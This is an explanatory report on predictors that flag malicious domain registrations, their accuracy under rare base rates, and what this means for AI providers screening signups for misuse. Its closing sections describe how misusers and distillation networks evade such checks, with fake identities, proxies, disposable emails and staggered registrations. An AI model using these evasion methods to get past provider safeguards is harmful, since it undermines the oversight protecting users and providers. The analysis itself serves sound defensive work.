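The third model uses clustering. It compares pairs of registrations on details including the registrant's name, address, email and phone number, and the registrar. It compares text by edit distance, so "Nowak" and "Nowack" are close, and checks whether categories such as the registrar are the same. It adds up the differences, giving more weight to details that have been better at separating malicious registrations from benign ones. The algorithm starts with each registration in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the remaining groups are too far apart. If quickparcel-fee24 is close enough to a group of malicious registrations, the model predicts that it is malicious.

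The final decision is a majority vote, so any two of the three models are enough to flag a domain. The clustering model therefore needs at least one of the two reputation models to flag the domain too. If the fraudster had used a new phone number and a popular email provider, the reputation models might not have flagged the domain, and its close match with last month's campaign would not have been enough.

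Premadoma retrains every day, which at first took about a billion edit-distance calculations to compare all the registrations. The team made training much faster by storing earlier results and by fixing the weights instead of recalculating them. They also chose simple models because EURid's lawyers need to know why the system stopped a registration, and a rule about a phone number is easier to explain than 100,000 weights. EURid (2025) reported that it still checks name patterns and delays the activation of suspicious domains.

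### BadDomains

The Polish system, BadDomains, looks only for phishing. Seweryn, Białczak and Chytry-Trzeciak (2026) built it at NASK, which runs the .pl registry and includes CERT Polska, the national team for responding to security incidents. CERT Polska's analysts handle phishing reports every day, so they know which companies criminals are currently imitating, and BadDomains uses this knowledge as an input to its predictions.

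It uses 224 features, about a third of them at least partly new. They cover much of the same ground as the other two systems, including reputation, timing and similarity to earlier phishing domains. Two additions matter most for the invented purchase:

- Contact checks test whether the registrant's details make sense. BadDomains looks up the address on a map service and scores how much of it is correct. Anna Nowak's street exists but the postcode is wrong, so the address gets an intermediate score. Other features look for badly formed phone numbers and for text that someone seems to have typed by hitting random keys.
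- Keyword checks compare the domain with a list of abused trademarks and words common in recent phishing domains. If criminals have been imitating Quickparcel this month, its name will be on the list. The system also measures edit distance to the keywords, so it can notice a misspelling.

Anna Nowak's phone number also counts against the purchase, because BadDomains checks whether earlier phishing domains used it, with a separate check for the past 90 days. The researchers consider personal data necessary because criminals often imitate the details of real people and companies instead of inventing them. They keep the full list of features secret.

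BadDomains combines the features with LightGBM, a program for building gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the domain contains a listed keyword and, if so, whether the postcode matches the city. One small tree makes many mistakes, so the program trains each new tree to correct the errors that remain after the earlier ones. The trees' combined output is a score between 0 and 1. This method handles combinations of features well. A courier's name in the domain or a wrong postcode may be innocent, but the two together can raise the score by more than either would suggest on its own.

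At first the system flagged every domain with a score of at least 0.5. The researchers later added a threshold that adjusts to the recent amount of phishing. Each day, the system counts how many of the past week's domains turned out to be phishing. If 15 out of 12,000 did, the threshold becomes that week's 15th-highest score, capped at 0.5. This lets the system flag domains with lower scores when few reach 0.5.

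BadDomains retrains once a day. It scores new registrations every two hours, and scoring takes about 22 minutes, so a fraudster may have a couple of hours before the system flags a name.

The systems would differ more if the fraudster bought only quickparcel-fee24, with a new phone number and a popular email provider. The DNS Abuse Institute says PREDATOR and Premadoma are both aimed primarily at bulk registrations. PREDATOR would have no spike or similar names to detect, and Premadoma would have little to connect the purchase to earlier ones. BadDomains could still use the courier's name and the faulty postcode. In a related criticism of Premadoma, Seweryn and colleagues argue that clustering helps against large campaigns but can make one-off phishing attacks harder to detect.

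### Labels that arrive late

All three systems learn from past registrations, but it may not yet be known which recent ones are abusive. A phishing domain appears benign in the records until someone reports it. In the .eu data, 73% of the domains that reached a blocklist did so within five days of registration. For .pl, just over 80% of phishing domains were detected within five days, but some took as long as 80 days.

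Because of this delay, a predictor can be trained on malicious domains labeled as innocent. Suppose CERT Polska doesn't list the 40 Quickparcel domains until Sunday. If BadDomains trained on all the available data on Wednesday, that data would include 40 apparently innocent domains with a courier's name, a faulty address and the same phone number. The model would then associate these features with innocent registrations, just as the fraudster might be returning to buy 40 more.

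Seweryn and colleagues leave a five-day gap between the training data and the test data, because a domain with no phishing label in its first few days may still turn out to be phishing. To test the system on domains registered on 20 March, they train it on registrations up to 14 March and leave out those from 15 to 19 March. If a domain from those five days has already been identified as phishing by the 20th, they still add it to the training data, since a phishing label is useful as soon as it arrives. The gap also makes the test more realistic, because a live system can't use labels from the future.

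The five-day gap is a compromise, because a longer gap would leave fewer mislabelled domains but remove more of the recent innocent registrations. Even with the gap, nearly a fifth of phishing domains from the last training day could still look innocent.

Premadoma handles the delay in much the same way, by dropping apparently benign registrations from the last five days. Desmet estimates that 19% of malicious domains never reach a blocklist. To account for these, Premadoma also leaves a supposedly benign registration out of training if its facilitator has a very bad reputation, because the blocklists may have missed it.

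PREDATOR's tests used a shorter wait. Hao trained it on 35 days of registrations, waited one day for more labels, and tested it on the following week before retraining. Shorter waits gave better results, but the labels for innocent domains came from a website-rating service that Hao consulted in June 2013, almost a year after the last registrations in the data, when the service had had plenty of time to notice bad domains. A registry running PREDATOR live would have had to choose its innocent examples without those later ratings, so it might have needed a longer wait.

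## How accurate have the predictions been?

In tests on past registrations, the main domain predictors found between about half and five-sixths of the abusive names and wrongly flagged roughly one in every 300 to 400 legitimate names. Live results have varied much more. For .eu, recall rose after launch, but the false positive rate rose almost tenfold. For .nl and .pl, recall fell by more than two-thirds. Some of the change is real, because abusers changed their behavior, and some comes from the labels, which become less reliable once a predictor is in use.

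| System | Setting | Period | Source of labels | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREDATOR (.com, .net) | Past data | Five months of 2012 | Blocklists and a spam trap | 70% | Not given | 0.35% |
| Premadoma (.eu) | Past data | Jul 2015 – May 2016 | Blocklists | 66% | 85% | 0.30% |
| RegCheck (.nl) | Past data | Aug – Nov 2022 | Netcraft's abuse reports | 48% | 22% | About 0.25% |
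| BadDomains (.pl) | Past data | Sep 2023 – Mar 2024 | CERT Polska's phishing list | 83% | 74% | About 0.25% |
| Premadoma (.eu) | Live | Jul 2017 – Dec 2018 | Blocklists | 86% | 72% | 2.86% |
| RegCheck (.nl) | Live | Feb – Jun 2023 | Netcraft for recall, analysts for precision | 9% | 20% | Not given |
| BadDomains (.pl) | Live | Nov 2024 – Apr 2025 | CERT Polska's phishing list | 11% | 38% | About 0.03% |
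| BadDomains, adjusted (.pl) | Live | Apr – Jul 2025 | CERT Polska's phishing list | 24% | 39% | About 0.05% |

"About" marks a rate calculated from the published figures. The table doesn't show which system is best, because the systems had different targets. BadDomains looks only for phishing, for example, while most of the blocklisted .eu names were used for spam.

### Tests on past data

Hao and colleagues report that PREDATOR, when tested on past .com and .net registrations, typically identified abusive names days or weeks before blocklists did. But the spammers in that data had no reason yet to evade PREDATOR.

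Desmet and his colleagues chose Premadoma's settings using registrations from June 2015, then tested the system on the following eleven months, retraining it for each day. They counted a name as malicious if it was on the Spamhaus or SURBL blocklists or in Google Safe Browsing, a service that warns people about dangerous sites. Premadoma had 66.23% recall, 84.57% precision and a false positive rate of 0.30%.

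The researchers also scored Premadoma against the 20 known .eu campaigns. It predicted 17 of them well, with 76.68% recall and 87.20% precision across all 20. The higher recall makes sense, because a system that looks for repeated details should do best on names that belong to a campaign.

Seweryn and colleagues mainly report the accuracy of BadDomains as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number:

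F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. A system that flagged every domain would have perfect recall, but its precision and F1 would be close to 0. F1 doesn't depend on how many legitimate domains a system correctly leaves unflagged. This is useful when almost every domain is legitimate, since a system that never flagged anything would be right more than 99% of the time.

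BadDomains scored 0.79 on 460,636 .pl domains, of which 3,950 were phishing. A simple search for suspicious keywords scored 0.04, because about 98% of the domains it flagged were legitimate. A version of Premadoma adapted to .pl scored 0.42. This version replaced one of Premadoma's algorithms and was used only to find phishing, so its score isn't a fair measure of the original. Still, the result suggests that a registry shouldn't expect another registry's results to carry over to its own domains.

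RegCheck, which SIDN built for its .nl registry, had more modest results. According to APNIC's *Assessing the risk of new .nl registrations using RegCheck* (2023), it tried to predict which names the security company Netcraft would report within 30 days of registration. SIDN's analysts could verify about ten registrants a day, so the team set the threshold to flag about that many. At that threshold, RegCheck had 47.80% recall and an estimated precision of 22.08%. A model with hand-set rules had 9.38% recall and 0.55% precision.

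The estimate of RegCheck's precision, 22.08%, is inexact because it depends on a small number of false alarms. The test data contained 341 malicious names and about 8,700 legitimate ones, and the team adjusted the result to match the real share of reported names in .nl, 0.15%. The published figure implies that RegCheck wrongly flagged about 22 of the legitimate names. If it had wrongly flagged 30, its precision would have been about 17%.

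The DNS Abuse Institute's *Survey of ML Approaches to Preventing Abuse* labels these RegCheck figures "live", but they come from past data. The survey also gives 60% precision for Domain Watch, the system that Nominet runs for .uk. It gives no recall, which makes the 60% hard to interpret, because a system can have high precision by flagging only the most obvious cases. Nominet has published little about how Domain Watch works.

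The Belgian registry, DNS Belgium, accepted many more flags in return for higher recall. In a test on .be registrations from January 2021 to March 2022, a machine-learning model that flagged 100 names a day found 85% of the malicious ones, compared with 52% for the registry's fixed rules at the same number of flags (SIDN Labs, 2023). DNS Belgium was receiving roughly 1,000 registrations a day, so 100 flags would have affected about one in ten.

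### Live operation

Between July 2017 and December 2018, Premadoma had 85.51% recall, 72.04% precision and a false positive rate of 2.86%. Desmet and Van Wesemael note that very large campaigns ran from October 2017 to March 2018. These probably raised recall, since Premadoma is designed to recognise campaigns.

The flags were much weaker in live use than in the test, but a higher share of malicious names made this harder to see. The live precision, recall and false positive rate together imply that almost 8% of new .eu names were malicious, compared with about 2.5% in the test. At 2.5%, the live recall and false positive rate would have given a precision of only about 43%. A flag multiplied the odds of abuse by about 220 in the test and, if the labels are right, by about 30 in live use.

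EURid suspended 58,966 domains in 2018 as part of a wider security programme. *Premadoma* (Spooren, Vissers and colleagues, 2019) says only that the work it describes contributed to these suspensions, so the figure isn't a count of the system's correct predictions.

RegCheck's precision hardly changed when SIDN began using it. Over three weeks in late 2022, it flagged 181 of 43,000 new names, and SIDN's analysts judged that 38 of them (21%) posed a risk. Flagged names with higher scores were no more likely to be judged risky, so a stricter threshold wouldn't have improved precision.

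Recall, however, seemed to fall sharply. Wabeke (2023), in *RegCheck*, compared the system's flags from February to June 2023 with Netcraft's reports and found that it had flagged only 46 of the 488 reported names, or 9.4%. The .nl registry prioritizes precision over recall, according to *Registry collaboration on detecting malicious registrations* (van den Hout and Geens, 2023), but that can't explain the fall, because RegCheck was flagging about 0.6% of registrations, roughly twice the share that the earlier test implies. SIDN had also added risk factors to the model by then, so the two results may describe slightly different systems.

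BadDomains went live on 29 November 2024 and had an F1 score of 0.17 over the next 132 days. Seweryn and colleagues attribute the fall in its score to drift. Phishers had largely moved to other top-level domains, and the share of new .pl names used for phishing had dropped from 0.85% to 0.15%.

A lower base rate reduces precision but doesn't by itself explain why recall fell from 83% to 11%. BadDomains had become much less likely to flag domains, wrongly flagging about one legitimate domain in 3,700, compared with one in 400 in the test. One likely reason is that it retrains daily on recent registrations. With fewer phishing domains in its training data, it would give lower scores, and fewer domains would reach the fixed threshold of 0.5.

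Results with the adjustable threshold support this explanation. On registrations from 10 April to 28 July 2025, BadDomains scored 0.19 with the old threshold and 0.30 with the new one. Recall doubled from 12% to 24%. With the new threshold, the system found about 30 more phishing domains but also raised just over 60 more false alarms. It still found a much smaller share of phishing than in the test, so the phishing that remained in .pl was probably also harder to recognise.

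In that last period, 242 of the 195,570 new domains were phishing. BadDomains found 59 of them, missed 183 and raised 94 apparent false alarms. F1 also equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. This gives 118 ÷ (118 + 94 + 183), or 0.30.

BadDomains had a recall of only 24%, but it found 47 of the 59 before any other source reported them. Eight of the 59 appeared in no other source. CERT Polska already has other ways to find phishing, so a predictor that catches a quarter of it early may well be worth running there. A registry that relied on BadDomains alone would miss most of the phishing in its domain.

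The version of RegCheck that DNS Belgium has used since March 2024 flags a much larger share of registrations. In DNS Belgium's *Blocking suspicious domains before they go live* (2025), the researcher Thomas Daniels said that holding back roughly 30% of registrations finds about 80% of the fraudulent ones. On those rough figures, a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by a little under three, so it is about as informative as knowing that a .com name was registered in a spike. The registry asks flagged registrants to identify themselves before their names go live, which lets its staff concentrate on the riskier registrations.

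### Abuse that the labels miss

All these scores depend on someone having noticed the abuse. *On the Potential of Proactive Domain Blacklisting* (Felegyhazi, Kreibich and Paxson, 2010), a forerunner of PREDATOR, used known bad domains to infer which others were likely to be malicious. Outside assessments later found 93% of the inferred domains suspect, but only 73% reached a blocklist. The measured accuracy of the predictions was therefore 93% or 73%, depending on who judged them.

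The gap for RegCheck is much larger. From February to June 2023 it flagged 2,293 names, and Netcraft reported 46 of them, which would make its precision 2%. SIDN's analysts reviewed 2,083 of the flagged names and judged 425 to be high-risk, which would make its precision 20%. If those 425 names also count as malicious, recall rises from 9% to about half, close to the result of the original test. That estimate is too high, because the analysts were reviewing RegCheck's flags and would not have seen most of the malicious names it missed. The true recall could be almost anywhere between 9% and about half.

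SIDN's identity checks provide some further evidence that many of the flags were justified. When the analysts consider a flagged name risky, they ask the registrant for proof of identity. In the larger of two such procedures, which covered 1,100 flagged domains between January and September 2023, SIDN verified the owner's identity for only 56. It seems unlikely that most of the other owners were honest, though an honest person might ignore the request or give up on a cheap domain.

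Some malicious domains never reach a blocklist because nobody uses them. Vissers, Janssen and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Domain Blacklisting Against Malicious DNS Registrations*. They looked at large campaigns in .eu and compared the blocklists with the requests that reached the registry's servers. When someone opens a website or a mail server checks a sender, a computer usually has to look up the domain's address, so a domain with no such traffic is probably dormant. Their comparison sorts a campaign's domains into four groups:

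| | Active | Dormant |
|---|---|---|
| On a blocklist | Blocked | Blocked before use |
| Not on a blocklist | Missed by the blocklists | Unused |

If Premadoma flags a domain in the bottom row, the flag counts as a false alarm. This is wrong for an active campaign domain that the blocklists missed. The unused domains are harder to judge. A spammer may have bought them as spares, or abandoned the campaign before needing them. Flagging such a domain identifies a malicious buyer but prevents no harm, and a blocklist can't be used to decide which of these aims a predictor should be scored on.

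EURid, the .eu registry, reported in *Identification of malicious domain names* (2019) that the study confirmed the prediction system could identify more malicious registrations than blocklist providers, and faster. EURid collaborated on the research and was describing its own system, but the claim fits the earlier finding that Premadoma's training data missed about 19% of malicious domains.

Seweryn and colleagues looked for missed phishing among BadDomains' 94 apparent false alarms. They checked the domains with two outside services, urlscan.io and VirusTotal, and found signs of phishing for 16. All 16 closely resembled earlier phishing domains, and VirusTotal had marked 11 of them as names that a program had probably generated. The researchers couldn't find a phishing page on any of the 16. CERT Polska requires such a page before it adds a domain to its list, but criminals often hide their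 pages from analysts.

If all 16 were phishing, BadDomains' precision would be 49% instead of 39%, and its F1 score 0.36 instead of 0.30. (The researchers describe the F1 gain as 22 percentage points, but it is 22% of the original score.) So missing labels account for only a small part of the fall from 0.79. The researchers describe checking only the false alarms, so they may have missed phishing that neither BadDomains nor anyone else noticed. Any such phishing would lower the true recall by an unknown amount.

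Labels can also be missing because nobody examined the domain. In the Belgian data that Robberechts used for a forerunner of RegCheck, 96.3% of about 1.08 million registrations had no label from a manual check or a blocklist. Staff had mostly checked registrations that the registry's old rules picked out, so the labels favoured those rules. A new model that found a different kind of fraud would score little better for it. Robberechts's model found 38% of the names with bad contact details, and 59% of its flags were apparently wrong. He also showed that staff had inconsistently labelled a group of 244 registrations by one person, which suggests that some of those flags were right.

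### How a predictor changes its own labels

When a registry acts on a prediction, it can no longer check whether the prediction was right. Suppose RegCheck correctly flags a phisher's domain and the registry holds it back. The phishing page never appears, so nobody reports it, and the domain looks the same in the records as an innocent customer's. As the registry gets better at stopping abuse, more of its correct flags will look like false alarms. Maarten Bosteels, who leads research at DNS Belgium, says RegCheck was hard to evaluate because the registry will never know whether the domains it withheld would have turned out to be malicious.

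DNS Belgium's solution is to train its model partly on domains that have waited more than 120 days for verification. Someone who hasn't proved their identity after four months is probably not a keen legitimate customer. But some honest people will lose interest or be unwilling to send an ID. If the training data counts them as fraudsters, the model may learn to flag similar people, and some of those will also give up, which will make the prediction look correct.

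BadDomains, by contrast, can raise its own measured accuracy. Its flags go to CERT Polska's analysts, who add a domain to the official list if they find a phishing page, and that same list is the ground truth for judging BadDomains. Seweryn and colleagues acknowledge this and present the live results mainly as evidence of how the system works alongside others.

Eight of the phishing domains were found only by BadDomains and would probably never have reached the list without it. Scored against a list without those eight, BadDomains would have had 22% recall and 33% precision, instead of 24% and 39%. The difference is modest, but it would grow if CERT Polska relied more on BadDomains and less on its other sources.

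Human review can introduce its own bias. SIDN's dashboard marks the details that led RegCheck to flag a name, and the analysts see these marks when they decide whether they agree. Their verdicts therefore depend partly on how persuasive they find those details. But they rejected about four in five flags, so they were not approving them automatically.

Wabeke calls RegCheck's recall a heuristic because the true number of malicious registrations is unknown, and he acknowledges that the evaluation isn't clean because RegCheck influences the data. A registry could get a cleaner measurement by letting a small random sample of flagged domains go live and tracking what happened to them, but some of those domains would be used to steal passwords.

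## What happens to accuracy when misusers are rare?

A predictor can become nearly useless when misusers are rarer, even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same. Its correct flags fall in proportion to the number of misusers, while its false alarms hardly change. Dangerous users probably make up a much smaller share of an AI service's users than spammers do of domain buyers, so this problem would be severe for an AI provider.

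### From recall to precision

Suppose N people sign up. Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. There are N × b misusers, and the system flags N × b × r of them. There are N × (1 − b) legitimate users, and it wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

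With PREDATOR's test results, r = 0.70 and f = 0.0035, the formula gives the following for 10 million signups:

| Base rate | Misusers caught | Misusers missed | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70,000 | 30,000 | 34,650 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 7,000 | 3,000 | 34,965 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 700 | 300 | 34,997 | 2% |
| 0.001% | 70 | 30 | 35,000 | 0.2% |

These are realistic volumes for a large registry. The PREDATOR study covered 12.8 million registrations over five months, according to TheDomains' *2 Universities Develop PREDATOR To Find Malicious Domains As Early As Registration* (2016). A false positive rate of 0.35% would mean about 44,000 false alarms in that period, or nearly 300 a day.

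The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds of misuse are the number of misusers for each legitimate user, b ÷ (1 − b), and a flag multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (r ÷ f)

At a base rate of 0.01%, the odds that a user is a misuser start at 1 to 9,999. PREDATOR's ratio of 200 raises them to 200 to 9,999, or about 1 to 50. A flagged user is then almost 200 times as likely as the average user to be a misuser, but about 98% of flagged users are not misusers.

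For half the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio must equal the number of legitimate users per misuser. At a base rate of 0.01%, that is about 10,000, or 50 times PREDATOR's ratio. Even perfect recall would raise the ratio only to 286 and precision to just under 3%. With recall unchanged, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.007%, or one wrong flag in 14,000 legitimate signups. The lowest rate among the registry results was about 0.03%, for BadDomains in its first months of live use, when it detected only 11% of the phishing.

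### The same arithmetic in real registries

The calculation can also be run backwards, to work out the base rate from a system's precision, recall and false positive rate. Sometimes the result can be checked against a separate count. On past data, Premadoma had a precision of 84.57%, or odds of about 5.5 to 1, and a likelihood ratio of 221. Dividing the odds by the likelihood ratio gives odds equivalent to a base rate of 2.4%, close to the 2.5% that Desmet found by counting blocklisted .eu names. A small difference is to be expected, because the test covered only eleven of the fourteen months in that count.

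Applying the same method to Desmet and Van Wesemael's results gives a base rate of nearly 8% for Premadoma's live period. Its precision of 72% in that period depended on this high base rate. If only 0.1% of new names had been malicious, the same likelihood ratio of about 30 would have given a precision of about 3%.

Something like this happened in Poland, where phishing in .pl became much rarer between the test of BadDomains and its live use. Seweryn and colleagues ran their adapted version of Premadoma on the same registrations, which gives two systems to compare. The likelihood ratios below follow from their published figures:

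| System | Period | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDomains | Test, Sep 2023 – Mar 2024 | 0.85% | About 330 | 74% |
| BadDomains | Live, Nov 2024 – Apr 2025 | 0.15% | About 400 | 38% |
| BadDomains, adjusted | Live, Apr – Jul 2025 | 0.12% | About 500 | 39% |
| Adapted Premadoma | Test, Sep 2023 – Mar 2024 | 0.85% | About 57 | 33% |
| Adapted Premadoma | Nov 2024 – Apr 2025 | 0.15% | About 65 | 9% |
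| Adapted Premadoma | Apr – Jul 2025 | 0.12% | About 70 | 8% |

Precision fell by about half for BadDomains and by three-quarters for the adapted Premadoma, even though a flag from either system became slightly stronger evidence of phishing. In the last period, BadDomains had a false positive rate of only about 0.05%, but most of its flags counted as wrong because phishing was so rare. If phishing had been as common as in the original test, the same likelihood ratio would have given a precision of about 81%.

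A system with a high likelihood ratio can still miss most misuse. BadDomains had its highest likelihood ratio when it found only a quarter of the phishing domains.

### How rare are misusers of AI services?

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish a base rate for misuse, so outsiders have to estimate one from counts of banned accounts and from threat reports, in which the companies describe misuse they have stopped. The two sources give estimates that differ by a factor of thousands because they measure different things.

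The high estimate of how common misusers are comes from bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, but not how many accounts were opened in that time. If between 50 million and 500 million were opened, which is a guess, the bans equal between 2% and 23% of new accounts, though some of the banned accounts will have been older. At those rates, a predictor with PREDATOR's likelihood ratio would have a precision of between 82% and 98%.

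But a ban is weak evidence that someone meant serious harm. Anthropic's total includes bans for breaching its usage policy, its consumer and commercial terms, and its rules on supported regions, and Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason. A student banned for using the service from an unsupported country to get help with an essay counts the same as someone banned for developing malware.

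The total also counts accounts, not customers, and one customer can have thousands. Some companies secretly use Claude for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's output. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each one as Anthropic bans it. One such network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), Anthropic linked about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three companies. A count of accounts would treat those three customers as 24,000 misusers. Because resellers replace banned accounts, banning them faster also increases the number of accounts to ban.

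The number of bans has also changed too much to reflect the intentions of ordinary users. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026). The two earlier reports mention only breaches of the usage policy, so they may not count the same things as the later ones. But that can't explain the eightfold jump in early 2026, because the wording had already changed by then. More users, a few enormous bot networks or better detection of them all seem more likely explanations than an eightfold rise in the share of users who mean harm.

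Some of the bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals (compared with 4% in late 2024) but only 0.4% of all bans. The true number of mistakes is probably higher, because an honest user may switch to a competitor instead of appealing. The total also leaves out misusers Anthropic failed to notice.

Threat reports cover cases closer to what most people mean by dangerous misuse. The report Anthropic released in September 2026 covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud and distillation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). It describes individual cases, which can't be turned directly into a misuse rate.

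OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports over 40 networks since February 2024, but this is a count of networks rather than accounts. A network may be small. In a case study published under the same title, someone developing malware used only "a small number of ChatGPT accounts". If the average was between 5 and 100 accounts, the 40 networks had between 200 and 4,000, or between one in 5 million and one in 250,000 of an assumed one billion ChatGPT accounts.

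The true rate must be higher, because OpenAI won't have found every network or publicly reported every one it found. If it reported only one in 25 networks, the upper estimate becomes one in 10,000. A reasonable working range for severe misuse is therefore one in a million to one in 10,000. This range excludes distillation, because a few companies with tens of thousands of accounts would dominate the figure.

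As a rough comparison, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the US centre that collects reports of child sexual exploitation. Most came from matching uploaded files against known abuse material. With the same guess of 50 million to 500 million accounts, that is one report for every 3,300 to 33,000 accounts. One user can be the subject of several reports, so the share of accounts involved may be lower.

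| What counts as misuse | Estimated base rate | Precision at a likelihood ratio of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation that leads to a ban | 2% to 23% | 82% to 98% |
| Child safety reports, if each concerns a different account | 0.003% to 0.03% | 0.6% to 6% |
| Severe misuse, excluding distillation | 0.0001% to 0.01% | 0.02% to 2% |

These ranges are based on guesses and could easily be several times too high or too low, but the gap between the first row and the last is so large that this hardly matters. Because of that gap, a provider's claim about precision is hard to interpret unless the provider also explains what it was predicting.

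Suppose a provider trains a predictor on all its past bans and finds that 90% of its flags are correct. Most of those bans may have been for bulk signups or for using the service in the wrong country, so the predictor will have learned to recognise these. If 1,000 of Anthropic's 11.4 million banned accounts had belonged to severe misusers, each correctly predicted ban would have had, on average, about a one in 11,000 chance of being one of them. The provider could correctly report 90% precision even if almost none of the people it flagged were dangerous.

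The last row also assumes that a predictor of severe misuse could reach a likelihood ratio of 200. PREDATOR reached that ratio against spammers, who buy domains in bulk, and it had over 100,000 spam domains to train on. A provider might have only a few thousand accounts from severe cases, many opened one at a time by people who looked ordinary.

### What a second check adds

A provider can improve precision by running a second check on the people it has flagged. Among the 10 million signups with a base rate of 0.01%, the first check flags 700 misusers and about 35,000 innocent people. Suppose 80% of misusers fail the second check and only 4% of legitimate users do, which is a likelihood ratio of 20. That leaves 560 misusers and 1,400 innocent people flagged, so precision rises from 2% to 29%.

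Working in odds gives the same answer more quickly. If the checks are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, giving 200 × 20 = 4,000. Odds of 1 to 9,999 then become 4,000 to 9,999, or about 0.4, which is a probability of 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 29%. Recall falls from 70% with the first check alone to 56% with both, because 140 of the misusers who failed the first check passed the second.

Flagging everyone who fails either check would be much worse. It would catch 94% of the misusers, but it would also flag over 4% of legitimate users, more than 400,000 people, and precision would drop to 0.2%.

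Independence here means that legitimate users who fail the first check are no more likely than other legitimate users to fail the second, and that the same holds among misusers. Real checks often don't meet this condition. Suppose the first check counts a VPN against a new user and the second compares the countries of the network address and the payment card. An honest person whose VPN connects through another country may well fail both because of the VPN.

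If 20% of the innocent people flagged by the first check also fail the second, instead of 4%, 7,000 of them remain flagged along with the 560 misusers. Precision is then about 7% instead of 29%. If the second check uses exactly the same evidence as the first, everyone who fails the first also fails the second, and precision stays at 2%.

Misusers' results can be correlated too, since a careless criminal may fail both checks. This helps, but the possible gain is small, because the share of flagged misusers who fail the second check can rise only from 80% to at most 100%. The share of flagged innocent people who fail it could rise from 4% to 100%.

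Premadoma's majority vote combines correlated checks, because its three models all use the same registration data. Voting can cancel out the quirks of one model, but it can't do much for an honest customer whose email provider and phone number both have a bad history, since both reputation models will probably rate the registration as riskier.

A more independent check needs a different kind of evidence, such as what the user asks for. Suppose that 100,000 of the 10 million users request a model with fewer limits on security work, and that half of the 1,000 misusers are among them. The base rate in this group would be 0.5%, fifty times higher than among all users, and a flag with a ratio of 200 would be correct about half the time. The provider would catch 350 misusers and wrongly flag about 350 other people.

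Even this example may be too optimistic, because security professionals are more likely than most people to use VPNs and separate email addresses, so a signup predictor might flag them unusually often. If it flagged honest applicants at five times the normal rate, it would flag about 1,740 of them, and precision would fall to 17%. To judge what a second check adds, a provider therefore has to measure how often that check wrongly flags innocent people whom the first check has already flagged, rather than rely on an error rate measured on ordinary users.

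## How do misusers get past signup checks?

Misusers get past signup checks by varying their details, spreading out their registrations, presenting someone else's identity, or using a domain or account that another person opened. Better prediction can help against the first two methods, because people who register in bulk usually leave a pattern. It helps little against stolen or resold accounts, because the person who signed up may have been honest.

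### Making registrations look unrelated

A predictor that links new registrations to known bad ones depends on misusers repeating themselves, as the people behind the .eu campaign c_14 did by using a single fake identity. But the people behind another campaign, c_15, used 98 fake registrants, whose details came from a tool for generating made-up data, according to Desmet and Van Wesemael. The campaign lasted more than eight months, and only 514 of its domains, or 27%, appeared on a blocklist, compared with 95% for c_14.

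These figures imply that c_15 had about 1,900 domains, or 19 for each fake registrant. A registry that recognised the one identity in c_14 could have linked over 1,000 domains to it, while recognising one in c_15 would have exposed only about 19. The registry would then have had to find the other identities separately.

Nearly 1,400 of the campaign's domains never appeared on a blocklist, so a predictor trained on blocklists could have treated them as examples of innocent registrations.

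But c_15's registrations still followed a pattern. The domain names consisted of two or three Dutch words, many of which recurred under different registrants, and the buyers registered the domains in batches of 8, 16, 24 or 32. Inventing 98 people is easy with the right tool, but varying everything else takes more planning, which these buyers hadn't done.

People who open AI accounts in bulk have similar habits. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used for distillation. The accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards, and residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home internet connections. Each of these hides information that a signup check might have used.

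In an earlier case, Anthropic found that accounts working for DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Accounts working for DeepSeek's competitor Moonshot were harder to link to each other because they were of several types and reached Claude by different routes. A provider may be able to see a shared payment card at signup, but it can see coordinated requests only after the accounts are in use.

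Some misusers hardly hide. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes someone who registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for an AI video service from 251 network addresses, or over 400 per address. A simple limit on signups per address would have stopped most of them. Kirk works for Okta, which sells sign-in and fraud-prevention software, and the company's two descriptions of the case differ on whether the attempts took one month or three years.

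### Spreading registrations over time

Nosyk and colleagues report that Spooren and colleagues, who designed Premadoma, argued that attackers could register domains on several days, with periods of inactivity in between, to evade predictors that look for bulk buying.

Suppose the fraudster in the earlier example buys two Quickparcel names a day for 20 days instead of 40 at once. Two names are too few to make a spike, so PREDATOR's batch features would show nothing unusual. Premadoma could still detect the phone number's bad record, so the fraudster would have to change the contact details as well as the timing.

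Waiting is also risky for attackers. The bank may cancel a stolen card before the fraudster has finished, and the first domains may reach a blocklist before the last ones are ready. Spooren and colleagues described what attackers could do, but not all attackers have done it. Even the attackers behind c_15, which lasted for months, bought their domains in batches.

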